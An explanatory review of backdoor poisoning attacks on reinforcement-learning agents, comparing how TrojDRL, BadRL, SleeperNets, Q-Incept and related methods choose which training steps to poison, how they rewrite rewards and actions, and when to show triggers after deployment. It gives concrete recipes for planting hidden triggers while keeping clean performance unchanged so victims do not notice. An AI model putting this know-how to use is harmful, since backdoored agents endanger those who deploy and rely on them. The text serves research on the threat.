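# Choosing which states and timesteps to poison in reinforcement-learning backdoor attacks

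## How a backdoor is trained into an agent, and why the choice of steps is a separate decision

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a driving simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a small part of the agent's training data. The trained agent then behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. When it does, the agent takes the target action, which the attacker chose in advance.

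Attackers keep the alterations few, because a heavily altered training run tends to produce an agent that performs badly and attracts attention. They therefore have to choose which moments to alter. They can pick moments at random or at regular intervals (uniform poisoning), or they can rank the moments by some property and alter only the highest-ranked ones (state selection). It is hard to establish whether state selection works better, and by how much, because attacks that use it often change other things at the same time.

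A backdoor can make an agent perform far worse than one that acts at random. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoored agent on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently. Without the trigger, the agent averaged 244 points per episode. With it, the agent kept firing the main engine, crashed and averaged −883, compared with −175 for a random agent.

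### States, rewards and values

At each timestep of training, the agent observes a state *s* (such as a game screen or a set of sensor readings), takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

Take a robot in a corridor with a door at the right-hand end. It earns 1 for reaching the door and 0 for every other move. Call the cell beside the door "near" and the next cell to the left "far". The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the return from a given step is the discounted sum of everything the agent earns from then on:

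return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that always walks right has a return of 1 from the near cell and 0.9 from the far cell. These returns are the values of the two states under that policy, written V(near) and V(far). Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. A step left from the near cell earns nothing and leaves the robot two moves from the door, so Q(near, left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, here 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so stepping left is a small mistake. If the far cell were a pit that ended the episode with a reward of −10, the advantage of the same step would be −10 − 1 = −11.

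Many training algorithms use advantages directly to update the policy. In actor-critic methods, one neural network represents the policy and another estimates V. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. So an attacker who wants the agent to take the target action in triggered states has to make that action's advantage look positive in those states.

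### The attacker's two aims

Write δ(*s*) for the state *s* with the trigger added, a⁺ for the target action and π⁺ for the policy of the poisoned agent. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, set out the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. The first is attack success:

maximise the average, over states *s*, of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(*s*))

An average of 1 means that the agent takes the target action in every triggered state. The second aim is stealth:

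minimise the average, over states *s*, of | V⁺(*s*) − V(*s*) |

Here V⁺ is the value of the poisoned policy and V is the value of a policy trained without interference, both measured in the original environment with no trigger. When the difference is zero, the two agents have the same expected return from every state, so a victim who checks only the agent's score would not notice the attack. Researchers usually test this in experiments by measuring the clean return, which is the total reward per episode when no trigger appears.

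The first formula averages over all states, which no experiment can do for a video game. Rathbun and colleagues let the agent play an episode without the trigger, then add the trigger to every observation in it and record how probable the target action becomes. Ma and colleagues count successes over the times the trigger appears and, when actions are continuous, count any action within a small tolerance of the target as a success. Both call the result the attack success rate. The sample of states matters more for attacks that choose which steps to poison. A backdoor trained on a few hand-picked kinds of state may work there and fail elsewhere, and a test restricted to those kinds would miss the failure.

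*TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, first appeared in 2019 and uses an older definition based on damage rather than obedience. The poisoned agent's return should be as low as possible when the trigger is present and close to a normal agent's when it is absent. The trigger should also make little difference to an unpoisoned agent, a condition that later definitions tend to leave out. Without that check, a collapse in score might show only that the trigger covers something the agent needs to see.

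### Uniform poisoning in TrojDRL

TrojDRL is still a standard baseline, and its recipe is short. Kiourti and colleagues attacked actor-critic agents as they learned five Atari games from the screen image. The trigger was a grey square, three pixels by three, in the top left corner, where it should have no bearing on play. Training lasted 80 million steps, and the attack altered 20,000 of them at regular intervals, which comes to one step in 4,000. On each of these poisoned steps:

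1. The attacker draws the square onto the state before the agent acts.
2. In the "strong" version, the attacker also overrides the agent's action, setting it to the target action on one poisoned step and to some other action on the next. In the "weak" version the agent chooses for itself.
3. The attacker replaces the reward with +1 if the action was the target action and −1 if it was anything else. Rewards in this setting run from −1 to 1, so these are the extremes.
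4. The learning algorithm updates both networks as usual.

A strong attacker uses a non-target action on half the poisoned steps so that the target action has a higher advantage than the others. If every poisoned step had a reward of +1, the value network would learn to assign a high value to any screen with a grey square, V would rise to match Q, and no action would stand out. Giving +1 for the target action half the time and −1 for other actions the other half keeps the average near 0 (ignoring what happens later in the game), so the target action has an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. When the researchers tried Breakout with only the +1 reward, the attack failed. The weak version produces the same contrast without the attacker choosing the actions, as long as the agent tries different ones.

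On all five games, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and they played as well as normally trained agents when it was absent. How much harm the trigger did depended on the game and the target action. The researchers counted how many consecutive triggered frames it took before the agent lost a life. In Breakout, the average was 24 frames under the strong attack, compared with 822 for a normal agent. In Crazy Climber, it was 423 compared with 664, with standard deviations of several hundred, but the triggered agent gained no points in that time and the normal one gained almost 14,000.

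The attacker decides which steps to poison in advance, without looking at the states, by writing a list with a 1 for each step to poison and a 0 for the rest. Kiourti and colleagues found that on Breakout, the same 20,000 poisoned steps failed to install the backdoor when bunched at the start, middle or end of training. That is one game, but it shows that placement alone can decide whether the attack works. The researchers left for later work any attack that chooses steps by monitoring the agent's learning, and warned that the monitoring could be resource-intensive.

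### What the budget buys

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned steps divided by all training steps, and the budget is the highest rate the attacker allows. In a run of 10 million steps, a rate of 0.025% means 2,500 poisoned steps, and a rate of 0.003% means 300, or one in about 33,000. If episodes last 1,000 steps each, an attacker at the lower rate poisons about one step in every 33 episodes.

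A poisoning rate that works in one run won't necessarily work in another. TrojDRL's 0.025% amounted to 20,000 examples of the trigger. The same rate in a run one-eighth as long would give only 2,500, which may not be enough. The rate needed also depends on the task. To compare attacks, Rathbun and colleagues set a budget of 0.03% for the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert, 0.5% for three driving and navigation tasks, and 0.005% for a simulated bitcoin trader. They chose budgets close to the lowest that worked, because lower ones badly weakened the attacks. The largest budget is 100 times the smallest, even before considering which states to poison. Some of this difference may come from the triggers. The trader's trigger was an extra on/off input with no other meaning, which was presumably easy to learn, while the Atari agents had to detect a small checkerboard on the screen.

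Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tradeoff in choosing the poisoning rate. A lower rate leaves the agent freer to learn its real task but may weaken the backdoor, and a higher rate does the reverse. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 1 million of the 80 million steps on Breakout, the agent never learned the game. Selecting which steps to poison is appealing because, if some steps teach the backdoor better than others, the attacker could lower the rate without weakening the backdoor.

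### Which steps, what trigger, what reward

An attacker chooses which steps to poison, what the trigger looks like, and what reward to write into the poisoned steps (sometimes along with a different action). Each choice can change without the others. TrojDRL poisons steps at regular intervals, uses a grey square as the trigger, and sets the reward to plus or minus 1. SleeperNets also chooses steps without regard to the state, drawing them at random from each episode, but it computes the reward from what happened later in the episode.

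The literature offers some direct support for treating the three as separable. BadRL, an attack that picks the states where the target action would do most harm, also optimises the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this trigger method does not depend on the rest of BadRL and would fit any backdoor attack, and they removed it before comparing BadRL with other attacks. Ma and colleagues removed it too. *TooBadRL* (2025) divides the problem further, optimising when the trigger appears, which part of the input carries it and what value it takes there. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on offline reinforcement learning (where the agent learns from a fixed record and never acts during training), focuses on the choice of steps. It describes random sampling as inefficient because some transitions (single recorded steps with their outcomes) contribute more to learning than others.

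Treating the choice of steps as a separate decision makes results easier to interpret. If a new attack selects its states, redesigns its trigger, rescales its rewards and then beats TrojDRL, the improvement could come from any of these changes or from their combination. Only an experiment that replaces the selection rule with a uniform one and keeps everything else the same can show whether the selection helped.

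### What the attacker can know when choosing

The choice also depends on when the attacker has to make it. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues distinguished inner-loop from outer-loop attacks, and TrojDRL and BadRL are both inner-loop attacks.

An inner-loop attacker works while the episode is running. At each step, the attacker sees the current state just before the agent does and must decide whether to add the trigger. The agent then acts, and the attacker can set the reward only after that. The attacker must therefore choose whether to add the trigger without knowing the agent's next action, the state that follows or how the episode ends. The choice can be based only on the current state, everything that has already happened and anything the attacker prepared beforehand, such as Q estimates learned on a private copy of the environment.

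An outer-loop attacker waits until the agent has finished the episode undisturbed. The attacker then receives the full list of states, actions and rewards, picks steps from it, rewrites them and passes the list on to the learning algorithm. Because the episode is complete, the attacker can calculate the return from every step, and can then look for steps with high returns or set a reward that cancels the return that followed.

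The two kinds of attack also differ in whether an altered action is carried out. When TrojDRL's strong version overrides an action, the paddle moves accordingly and the game continues from there. An outer-loop attacker, as Rathbun and colleagues stress, changes the action only in the record, so the altered action never takes place in the environment. If an outer-loop attacker leaves actions unchanged, the record contains the target action only as often as ordinary play produces it, because the agent chose its actions while looking at clean states. Ma and colleagues note that the target action can be rare when actions are continuous, so they gave every attack in their study a module for altering actions.

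An outer-loop attacker sees more of training than an inner-loop attacker, but may need deeper access to do so. The SleeperNets paper claimed that both kinds of attack need the same access, assuming that the attacker has already broken into the machine where training runs. Two years later, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, said that an outer-loop attack often needs malware with direct access to the victim's memory. It studies an attacker who only publishes a doctored simulator. This attacker is confined to the inner loop and often cannot read the rewards, because many simulators return only the next state and the victim's own code computes the reward. The paper's attack for this setting adds the trigger at random. Without rewards, the attacker cannot rank steps by return, so rules that rely on returns require deeper access than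 uniform poisoning does.

### Why one step is not like one picture

Backdoor attacks began with image classifiers. The attacker stamps a pattern on some of the training pictures and changes their labels, leaving the other pictures unchanged. An agent in a game produces its own training data as it plays, and its current action affects what it sees next. Kiourti and colleagues name this as one of the features that set reinforcement learning apart.

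In Breakout, letting the paddle drift right is harmless while the ball is travelling upwards but loses a life just before the ball comes down. A triggered Breakout agent survived for 24 frames, which the researchers observe is roughly the time between two hits of the ball. This suggests that most of those frames were harmless and the damage came at the one moment when the paddle had to be in the right place. Timing also matters during training for an inner-loop attacker who overrides actions, since a forced move at the wrong moment ends the game and cuts off all the states that would have followed.

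Later rewards can also outweigh the reward that the attacker writes in. Rathbun and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny environment in which one action ends the episode with nothing and the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. If the first is the target action and the attacker is limited to rewards between 0 and 1, the target action is worth at most 1 in the triggered starting state. The alternative is worth γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 for any γ above one half and is 99 at the common setting of γ = 0.99. No reward the attacker is allowed to write will then make the target action look best. In a state where both actions lead to the same future, a reward of 1 is enough. Whether a given reward is large enough therefore depends partly on the state, so the attacker's three decisions are not fully independent.

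A bonus on a poisoned step also raises the apparent value of the clean steps that lead to it, because the return at a clean step includes all later rewards. Rathbun and colleagues constructed an environment with a short route and a long route to the goal, in which fixed bonuses on poisoned steps give the long route a higher return because it offers one more chance of a bonus. The agent then learns to take the long route even when no trigger is present. In their example, this happens only when γ is greater than 1 minus the poisoning rate. With γ at 0.99, the attacker would have to poison more than 1% of steps, far above the budgets most of these attacks use. The example therefore proves that the harm is possible but gives little evidence of how often a sparse attack causes it.

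These points make it plausible that some steps matter far more to an attacker than others, but uniform poisoning can still work well. On Atari, poisoning evenly spaced steps was enough for near-perfect success, so a selection rule could improve little except the number of steps. Other tasks leave more room for improvement. When Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version of TrojDRL on a highway-merging task with a poisoning budget of 0.5%, the agent took the target action only 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three training runs.

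## Poisoning the states where the target action does most damage

An attacker can try to get more from each poisoned step by choosing moments when the target action would hurt the agent most. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) built the attack in *BadRL* on this idea. They criticized earlier attacks for ignoring how a poisoned step affects the agent's later rewards. As an example of a wasted step, they gave the opening screen of Breakout, where a wrong move may not affect whether the agent fails.

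### The price of one wrong move

BadRL scores each state by its attack value, V_A:

V_A(*s*) = Q\*(*s*, a\*) − Q\*(*s*, a⁺)

Here a\* is the best action in state *s*, a⁺ is the target action, and Q\* is the expected return from taking a given action now and playing perfectly afterwards. The attack value is the target action's advantage under perfect play, with the sign reversed. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero wherever the target action is the best one. In the corridor example, stepping left from the cell beside the door has an attack value of 0.19, or 11 if the step leads into the pit.

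Cui and colleagues illustrate the score with two Breakout screens. On both, the best action is to move right and the attacker's target action is to stay still. On one screen, the ball is far enough away that the paddle can stay still for a step and still catch it, so the attack does almost no damage. The attacker instead poisons the other screen, where the paddle must move right immediately to catch the ball.

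Because Q\* is calculated assuming optimal play after the mistake, the attack value measures the damage from a single wrong action. It doesn't measure the damage from repeated mistakes, each of which can lead to a state where the next does more harm. For example, holding a paddle still for one step while the ball is far away does almost no harm, but holding it still for twenty steps may make it miss the ball.

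### From a score to a choice

BadRL is an inner-loop attack, so the attacker has to decide about each step before the agent acts. The attacker prepares by practising on a simulator, which yields an estimate of Q\* and a policy of the attacker's own. The attacker also picks a source action, which is the action the agent ought to be taking when the attack strikes (moving right, in the Breakout illustration). Then, at each training step:

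1. If the poisoned steps so far have used up the budget, the attacker does nothing.
2. The attacker runs the prepared policy on the current state. If it doesn't choose the source action, the attacker leaves the step alone.
3. If it does, the attacker computes the attack value and adds it to a running list of the values from all such states so far.
4. If the new value is in the top *k*% of the list, the attacker poisons the step.

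With the running list, the attacker doesn't have to fix a threshold in advance. That would be awkward because attack values have a different scale in every game and the agent reaches different states as it improves. The list is unreliable at the start because the first value has nothing to be compared with, so it always qualifies, however low it is.

If the attack is restricted to one source action, the agent has to learn only one kind of mistake, such as staying still when it should move right. Cui and colleagues advise choosing a target action that differs in meaning from the action it replaces. In Breakout, they consider staying still to be further from moving right than from firing the ball. The restriction also narrows their formal goal, which requires the target action only in the states the attacker has targeted, whereas Rathbun and colleagues measure success as an average over all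 states. Cui and colleagues prove that some policy meets their goal and keeps its normal clean return, provided that triggered states never occur naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. The proof doesn't show that a few hundred poisoned steps are enough to produce such a policy.

On poisoned steps, BadRL overrides actions and rewards much as the strong version of TrojDRL does, but it sets the reward to plus or minus the game's smallest positive reward instead of plus or minus 1. Unlike TrojDRL, it also optimises the trigger's position and colours so that training on triggered screens updates the policy network in a similar direction to training on clean ones. Cui and colleagues expect this to stop the agent from forgetting the backdoor during the long stretches of clean training between poisoned steps.

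### A paddle game

Suppose an attacker wants the paddle to stay still in a paddle game with episodes of 100 steps. For simplicity, the best action is always to move right. The ball is far away for 90 steps, and staying still at each of them lowers the return by 0.1. The ball is near for the next nine, and staying still at each lowers the return by 1.5. The last step is the paddle's final chance to reach the ball, and staying still then lowers the return by 8.

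| | Attack value | Steps per episode | Share of poisoned steps, uniform | Share, top 10% | Share, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far | 0.1 | 90 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball near | 1.5 | 9 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Last moment | 8 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Average attack value | | | 0.305 | 2.15 | 8 |

When an attacker poisons uniformly, nine in ten of the poisoned steps fall at moments when the target action hardly matters. With *k* set to 1, BadRL picks only the last moment of each episode, and with *k* set to 10, it also picks the nine steps when the ball is near. Apart from the first few entries on the list, it never picks a step when the ball is far away.

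The budget is a much tighter limit than *k*. A run of 10 million steps contains 100,000 last moments, and a budget of 0.003% covers 300 of them. Which 300 depends on how the attacker applies the budget, which Cui and colleagues describe in two different ways. In their text, the attacker stops once the number of poisoned steps reaches the limit for the whole run. In the paddle game, the budget would run out in the first 300 episodes, or the first 0.3% of training. This could be a serious weakness, since Kiourti and colleagues found that poisoned steps bunched at the start of training failed to install a backdoor on Breakout.

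In the pseudocode, the attacker instead compares the number of poisoned steps so far with the number of training steps so far, so it has to wait about 33,000 steps between poisoned steps. BadRL then spaces its poisoned steps almost as evenly as TrojDRL does, because the selection rule delays each one by at most an episode, until the next last moment. With *k* at 10, the delay would usually end when the ball next comes near, because those steps come first.

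### Damaging states are harder to poison

The attack value measures how much the attacker gains if the agent obeys the trigger in a given state. However, a high attack value also makes it harder to train the agent to obey the trigger there.

Suppose that at the last moment in the paddle game, the attacker sets the reward to +1 for staying still and −1 for moving right, when neither action would normally earn anything. The altered rewards favour staying still by 2, but missing the ball reduces later reward by 8, so staying still looks worse by 6. The same rewards make staying still look better by 0.5 when the ball is near and by 1.9 when it is far. With *k* at 1, the attacker would therefore poison only the last-moment state, the one where the altered rewards are too small to work.

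This arithmetic treats each state separately, but a neural network applies what it learns on one screen to others, so the result may not hold in practice. Still, Rathbun and colleagues noticed something similar across tasks. Their highway-merging task was the hardest for inner-loop attacks, and they suspect this is because merging right at the wrong time can easily cause a collision. BadRL, which they reran with a plain trigger, almost never succeeded there. Most attacks worked on their bitcoin trader, even though the target action was to bet everything on a falling price during a boom. They think this is because the trader can correct its mistake the next day and risks only one day's price change.

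### Results on four Atari games

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL on Pong, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, with five training runs per game and 30 test episodes per run. They poisoned 0.003% of training steps on Pong and Breakout and 0.002% on the other two. The table compares BadRL with TrojDRL at the same rates. "Return lost" is the drop caused by the trigger, relative to a normally trained agent. Both it and clean return are percentages of the normal agent's return.

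| Game | Attack | ASR | Return lost | Clean return | Test steps with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7% |
| | TrojDRL | 99.4% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 12.5% |
| Breakout | BadRL | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 0.5% |
| | TrojDRL | 26.8% | 3.1% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| Q\*bert | BadRL | 100% | 75.9% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| | TrojDRL | 35.3% | 5.4% | 78.0% | 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | BadRL | 100% | 76.1% | 99.2% | 4.9% |
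| | TrojDRL | 15.9% | 32.6% | 95.5% | 8.6% |

BadRL's success rate was 100% in every run on every game. TrojDRL matched this only on Pong. On Q\*bert, TrojDRL's success rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, which suggests the backdoor worked in some runs but not in others.

Cui and colleagues gave both attacks the same poisoning rate, which is a fair way to find out which works better at such low rates. But their rates of 0.003% and 0.002% are about an eighth and less than a tenth of the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues used for TrojDRL. At 0.025%, TrojDRL had already reached 99% or more, including on Breakout. So the experiment shows that BadRL can succeed with far fewer poisoned steps, but it doesn't show that uniform poisoning fails when the attacker can poison more of them.

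Cui and colleagues also measured the success rates on different kinds of state. Each rate is the share of test steps with the trigger on which the agent took the target action. For BadRL, they showed the trigger in selected states with high attack values, like those the agent had trained on. For TrojDRL, they showed it on consecutive steps, whatever the state. A backdoor that works only in states with high attack values would still score 100% on BadRL's test, though an attacker who plans to use the trigger only in those states may not mind.

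The two attacks also use different triggers, and the trigger mattered a great deal on Breakout. Cui and colleagues tested BadRL-CE, a variant of BadRL that optimises the trigger by a more conventional method. Its success rate on Breakout was 0.4%, compared with 100% for the full attack, though it still reached 100% on Pong and Q\*bert. Cui and colleagues attribute BadRL's effectiveness on Breakout largely to its decisions about when to attack, but the BadRL-CE result suggests that those decisions achieve little there without the right trigger.

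The speed of learning on Breakout is also hard to reconcile with the poisoning rate. Cui and colleagues report that BadRL reached 100% success after 30,000 training steps. If these are steps of the game, a rate of 0.003% would have allowed about one poisoned step by then. Perhaps they are network updates instead, or the attacker used much of the whole run's poisoning budget early, as the strict limit in the text allows. Otherwise, the success must have come mostly from the optimised trigger, with hardly any training on poisoned steps.

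### The attacker needs a simulator

To compute attack values, the attacker needs to know how much the best action and the target action are each worth in every state encountered, which uniform poisoning doesn't require. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can interact with a simulator of the clean environment for as long as necessary before the attack begins, and they note that earlier work assumed the same. They give the example of an attacker who targets a self-driving car and collects data by driving their own car around similar areas. They describe the attack as black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm or the environment's inner workings.

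Rathbun and colleagues object that BadRL assumes the attacker has far too much access. They say it needs full access to the victim's training environment, which is unlikely if that environment is proprietary. They add that optimising the trigger requires gradients from the agent's own policy network. This is hard to reconcile with calling the attack black-box, since computing those gradients requires access to the model's internals.

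The simulator requirement matters more for some tasks than for others. Anyone can download an Atari game, but a company's private driving simulator is much harder to get. The attacker's own car is a poor substitute, because estimating an attack value requires measuring the harm the wrong action does, and the most informative experiments would be crashes. An attacker who has broken into the training machine, as Rathbun and colleagues assume in their own work, might be able to copy the simulator too, although this wouldn't help if the agent trains in the physical world.

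The estimates don't have to be exact, because BadRL uses them only to rank states. Suppose the attacker's estimated attack values in the paddle game are wrong by up to 1 in either direction. The last moment would still score at least 7, well above any other step. But steps with the ball near could score as low as 0.5 and steps with the ball far away as high as 1.1, so the attacker would sometimes confuse them. A rough simulator may therefore be good enough to find the few most damaging moments but of little use for ranking the rest. How rough it can be is an open question in a game where attack values change gradually from one step to the next.

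### When to show the trigger after deployment

Once the agent is in use, the attacker can no longer change its rewards or override its actions, and can only add the trigger to what the agent sees. Each time the trigger appears, someone may notice it. Kiourti and colleagues started at a random moment and showed the trigger on every frame until the agent lost a life. Cui and colleagues showed the trigger only in states with high attack values, using the same kind of rule as in training.

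Attack value is easier to justify for choosing when to show the trigger after training than for choosing which states to poison during training, because it measures exactly the damage the attacker now wants to cause. In the paddle game, showing the trigger once at a random step lowers the agent's return by 0.305 on average, while showing it at the last moment lowers it by 8, about 26 times as much. In the Breakout experiment, BadRL's trigger appeared on about one step in 200 and reduced the agent's return by 85%.

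Most of the table's results don't isolate the effect of timing. TrojDRL's backdoor mostly failed on three of the games, and timing can't help if the agent ignores the trigger. Cui and colleagues also made TrojDRL show its triggers consecutively until it reached twice BadRL's number or the game ended, so a burst may have missed critical moments that triggers spread over the episode could hit. Pong gives the fairest comparison because both backdoors worked almost every time. BadRL removed all of the agent's return with triggers on 4.7% of steps, while TrojDRL removed 88% with triggers on 12.5%. Better timing is a likely reason, although the two attacks also used different triggers.

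An attacker can also learn when to trigger the backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a backdoor for competitive games in which the trigger is a set of moves by the opponent. A separate network takes the current observation and outputs a number, and the opponent begins the trigger moves when that number is positive. The network is trained to maximize the opponent's own reward minus a penalty for each step spent on trigger moves, so a higher penalty makes the attack sparser. Because the network learns directly from the opponent's results, it can in principle account for how one trigger affects what later ones achieve, whereas an attack value is calculated for each wrong move as if it were the last.

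Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested timing more directly by varying when they showed the trigger to the same backdoored agent. They studied behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and never sees a reward. The task was Car Racing, a simple driving game with five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. They stamped a small patch on 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, without changing any of the recorded actions. A policy trained on the poisoned recordings accelerated 96% of the time when it saw a solid red patch, and 80% of the time when the patch was a fixed pattern of random noise.

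They then allowed an attacker to show the patch 100 times per drive. One version of the attack chose the 100 moments at random. The other used the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible actions:

H(*s*) = −Σ π(*a* | *s*) log π(*a* | *s*)

Entropy near zero means that the policy is almost certain what to do. The attacker showed the patch whenever entropy was below 0.005 and the policy wasn't already choosing to accelerate, and stopped after 100 times. Kalra and colleagues reasoned that if only one action is suitable and it isn't accelerating, then accelerating is probably a serious mistake. (Their conclusion describes these as states of high uncertainty, but the rule they define and test selects the opposite.)

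| Patch | No trigger shown | 100 random triggers | 100 entropy-timed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

These are average scores over 100 drives. Random triggers lowered the agent's score by less than 5% with either patch. Entropy-timed triggers lowered it by about a third with the noise patch and catastrophically with the red one. The red-patch result for entropy-timed triggers is very imprecise. Its standard error of 1,179 implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000 between drives, so a few extreme failures may account for much of the average. The corresponding noise-patch result has a standard error of 16, so it is better evidence that timing matters.

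It is less clear that entropy was the reason. The attacker who used it also skipped every moment when the car was already accelerating, and the random attacker didn't. The poisoned 5% of acceleration frames made up 2.31% of the recordings, so the expert was accelerating in about 46% of frames. If the trained policy behaved similarly, nearly half the random triggers would have changed nothing. The entropy rule may also have bunched its triggers together, since the attacker used them on the first 100 moments that qualified. Accelerating through a bend for several steps is more dangerous than doing so for one. A third attacker, choosing at random among the moments when the car wasn't accelerating, would have separated some of these effects.

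Entropy takes much less computation than attack value. The attacker needs no simulator or rewards, only the policy's action probabilities at each moment, though someone who just holds a sticker in front of a camera wouldn't have those either. Entropy also predicts damage less reliably, because a policy can be certain about a choice that hardly matters. In the paddle game, a well-trained agent might be sure that it should move right while the ball is still far away. The attacker would then use triggers on steps where a wrong move loses only 0.1, and might have none left for the last moment. Kalra and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the environment) could improve the timing, but this would bring back BadRL's main requirement.

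Their experiment also weakens the case for selecting damaging states during training. They poisoned only frames in which the expert was accelerating, so the target action was already correct and its attack value was close to zero. The agent still accelerated when the patch appeared in bends, where doing so did real harm. Behavioural cloning has no rewards that could outweigh the backdoor, so the result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. But it shows that an agent can learn a trigger in harmless states and act on it in dangerous ones, in which case an attacker could wait until after deployment to look for damaging moments.

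## Choosing steps after the episode has ended

An outer-loop attacker can choose which steps to poison after an episode ends, so it doesn't have to predict outcomes as BadRL's attacker does. In the paddle game, for example, it can first check the record to see which way the agent moved at the last moment and whether the agent caught the ball.

SleeperNets uses this hindsight only to set rewards, cancelling what the agent earned after each poisoned step. In a successful episode, this can push the reward far outside its normal range. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proposed Q-Incept, an attack that uses hindsight differently. The attacker looks for steps that turned out well and changes the record so that the target action appears to have led to the good outcome. The final version of the paper appeared at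 the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

One drawback of waiting is that an attacker who only edits finished records can't measure the backdoor's success rate, because doing so means showing the agent the trigger while it acts. *UNIDOOR* (2025), by contrast, describes an attack that tracks this rate step by step during training.

### Taking credit for a good move

Rathbun and colleagues start from an idealised attack. Whenever the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state, the environment secretly carries out the best action instead. The agent then learns that the target action leads to the best available outcome, and the attacker adds a bonus on top. Write a\* for the best action, L and U for the lowest and highest normal rewards, and r̂ for the reward on the previous step. In a triggered state, the actions are worth:

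target action: Q(*s*, a\*) + (r̂ − L)/γ

any other action *a*: Q(*s*, *a*) − (U − r̂)/γ

Since r̂ lies between L and U, neither the bonus nor the penalty can be negative, and a\* is by definition at least as good as *a*. The target action therefore has the highest value. (The formulas leave out a cap that keeps the altered rewards between L and U.) In the tiny environment described earlier, a reward of 1 for the target action was too small to outweigh a future worth 99. Here the target action leads to both the reward and that future, so it is worth 100.

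An attacker who edits the record of a finished episode can't control the agent's moves, because they have already happened. The attacker can only find steps where the agent made a good move and change the recorded action to the target action. The choice of steps therefore matters more than in TrojDRL, because relabelling a bad move would link the target action to a bad outcome.

At the last moment in the paddle game, for example, altered rewards alone couldn't make up for the loss of 8 from staying still. A Q-Incept attacker would find an episode in which the agent moved right and caught the ball, add the trigger to that step and replace "move right" with "stay still". The agent then trains on a record in which it stayed still, earned +1 and caught the ball anyway, so the loss of 8 never appears in its training data.

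### The attack step by step

After each episode, the attacker does the following:

1. Update the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
2. Give every step a score, F, using an estimate of Q learned from the agent's own data.
3. Multiply the poisoning rate by the length of the episode, round down, and draw that many steps at random, favouring those where F is far from zero in either direction.
4. Add the trigger to the recorded state in each chosen step. If F is positive, change the recorded action to the target action.
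5. Set the step's reward to the highest seen so far if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest if it isn't.
6. Adjust the reward on the step before to cancel out this change, without leaving the range seen so far.
7. Pass the record to the victim's learning algorithm, then update the Q estimate.

The attacker learns the Q estimate, Q̂, with DQN, which trains a neural network to predict the return from each action. Because the data come from the victim's training run, the attacker doesn't need a private simulator, unlike BadRL's attacker. However, Q̂ is close to random at first, so the attacker waits until 4% to 10% of training has passed before poisoning. Training the extra network also slows the run. On Q\*bert, Rathbun and colleagues measured 730 simulation steps per second with Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 with SleeperNets and 987 with TrojDRL.

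After the episode ends, the attacker knows which action the agent took instead of having to predict it, and the real outcome stays in the record that the agent learns from. But the attacker still ranks the steps by an estimate of their value, because F depends on Q̂.

The adjustment in step 6 is meant to protect the agent's clean behaviour. Suppose a step normally earns 0, the attacker raises its reward to 1, and γ is 0.99. This raises the return from the previous step by 0.99, so the attacker lowers the previous step's reward by 0.99. This doesn't work if that reward is already at the bottom of the range. Rewards on Q\*bert ran from 0 to 1 in these experiments, so if the previous step earned 0, its reward couldn't be lowered and the step would look better than it was.

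*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that manage mobile networks, describes Q-Incept as injecting synthetic transitions into the agent's stored data. In the original attack, the attacker edits real transitions, changing the observation, the rewards and often the action, but doesn't have to invent what happened next.

The procedure suits PPO, which the victims use in the main experiments, because PPO trains on each record briefly and then discards it. A victim that trains with DQN stores old steps and reuses them, so steps poisoned early on would reflect an outdated Q̂. For these victims, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned the steps as DQN drew them from storage. On Q\*bert, the success rate was 93% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 89% at 1%.

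### What the score measures

The score compares the value of what the agent did with an average:

F(*s*, *a*) = Q̂(*s*, *a*) − E[Q̂(*s*′, *a*′)]

E is the average over states *s*′ and actions *a*′ when the agent follows its policy π in the clean environment. The attacker approximates π with a softmax, which gives each action *a*′ in state *s*′ a probability proportional to exp(Q̂(*s*′, *a*′)).

Rathbun and colleagues don't explain how to draw *s*′, and the score means different things depending on the answer:

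- If *s*′ is any state that the agent tends to visit, the average is a single benchmark for the whole task. F is then high when the agent is in a good position, even if its latest move was a poor one. An attacker could end up relabelling mistakes made in winning positions.
- If *s*′ is the next state, as it is in the paper's other formulas, most of the later reward cancels out. F is then close to the reward for the step itself.
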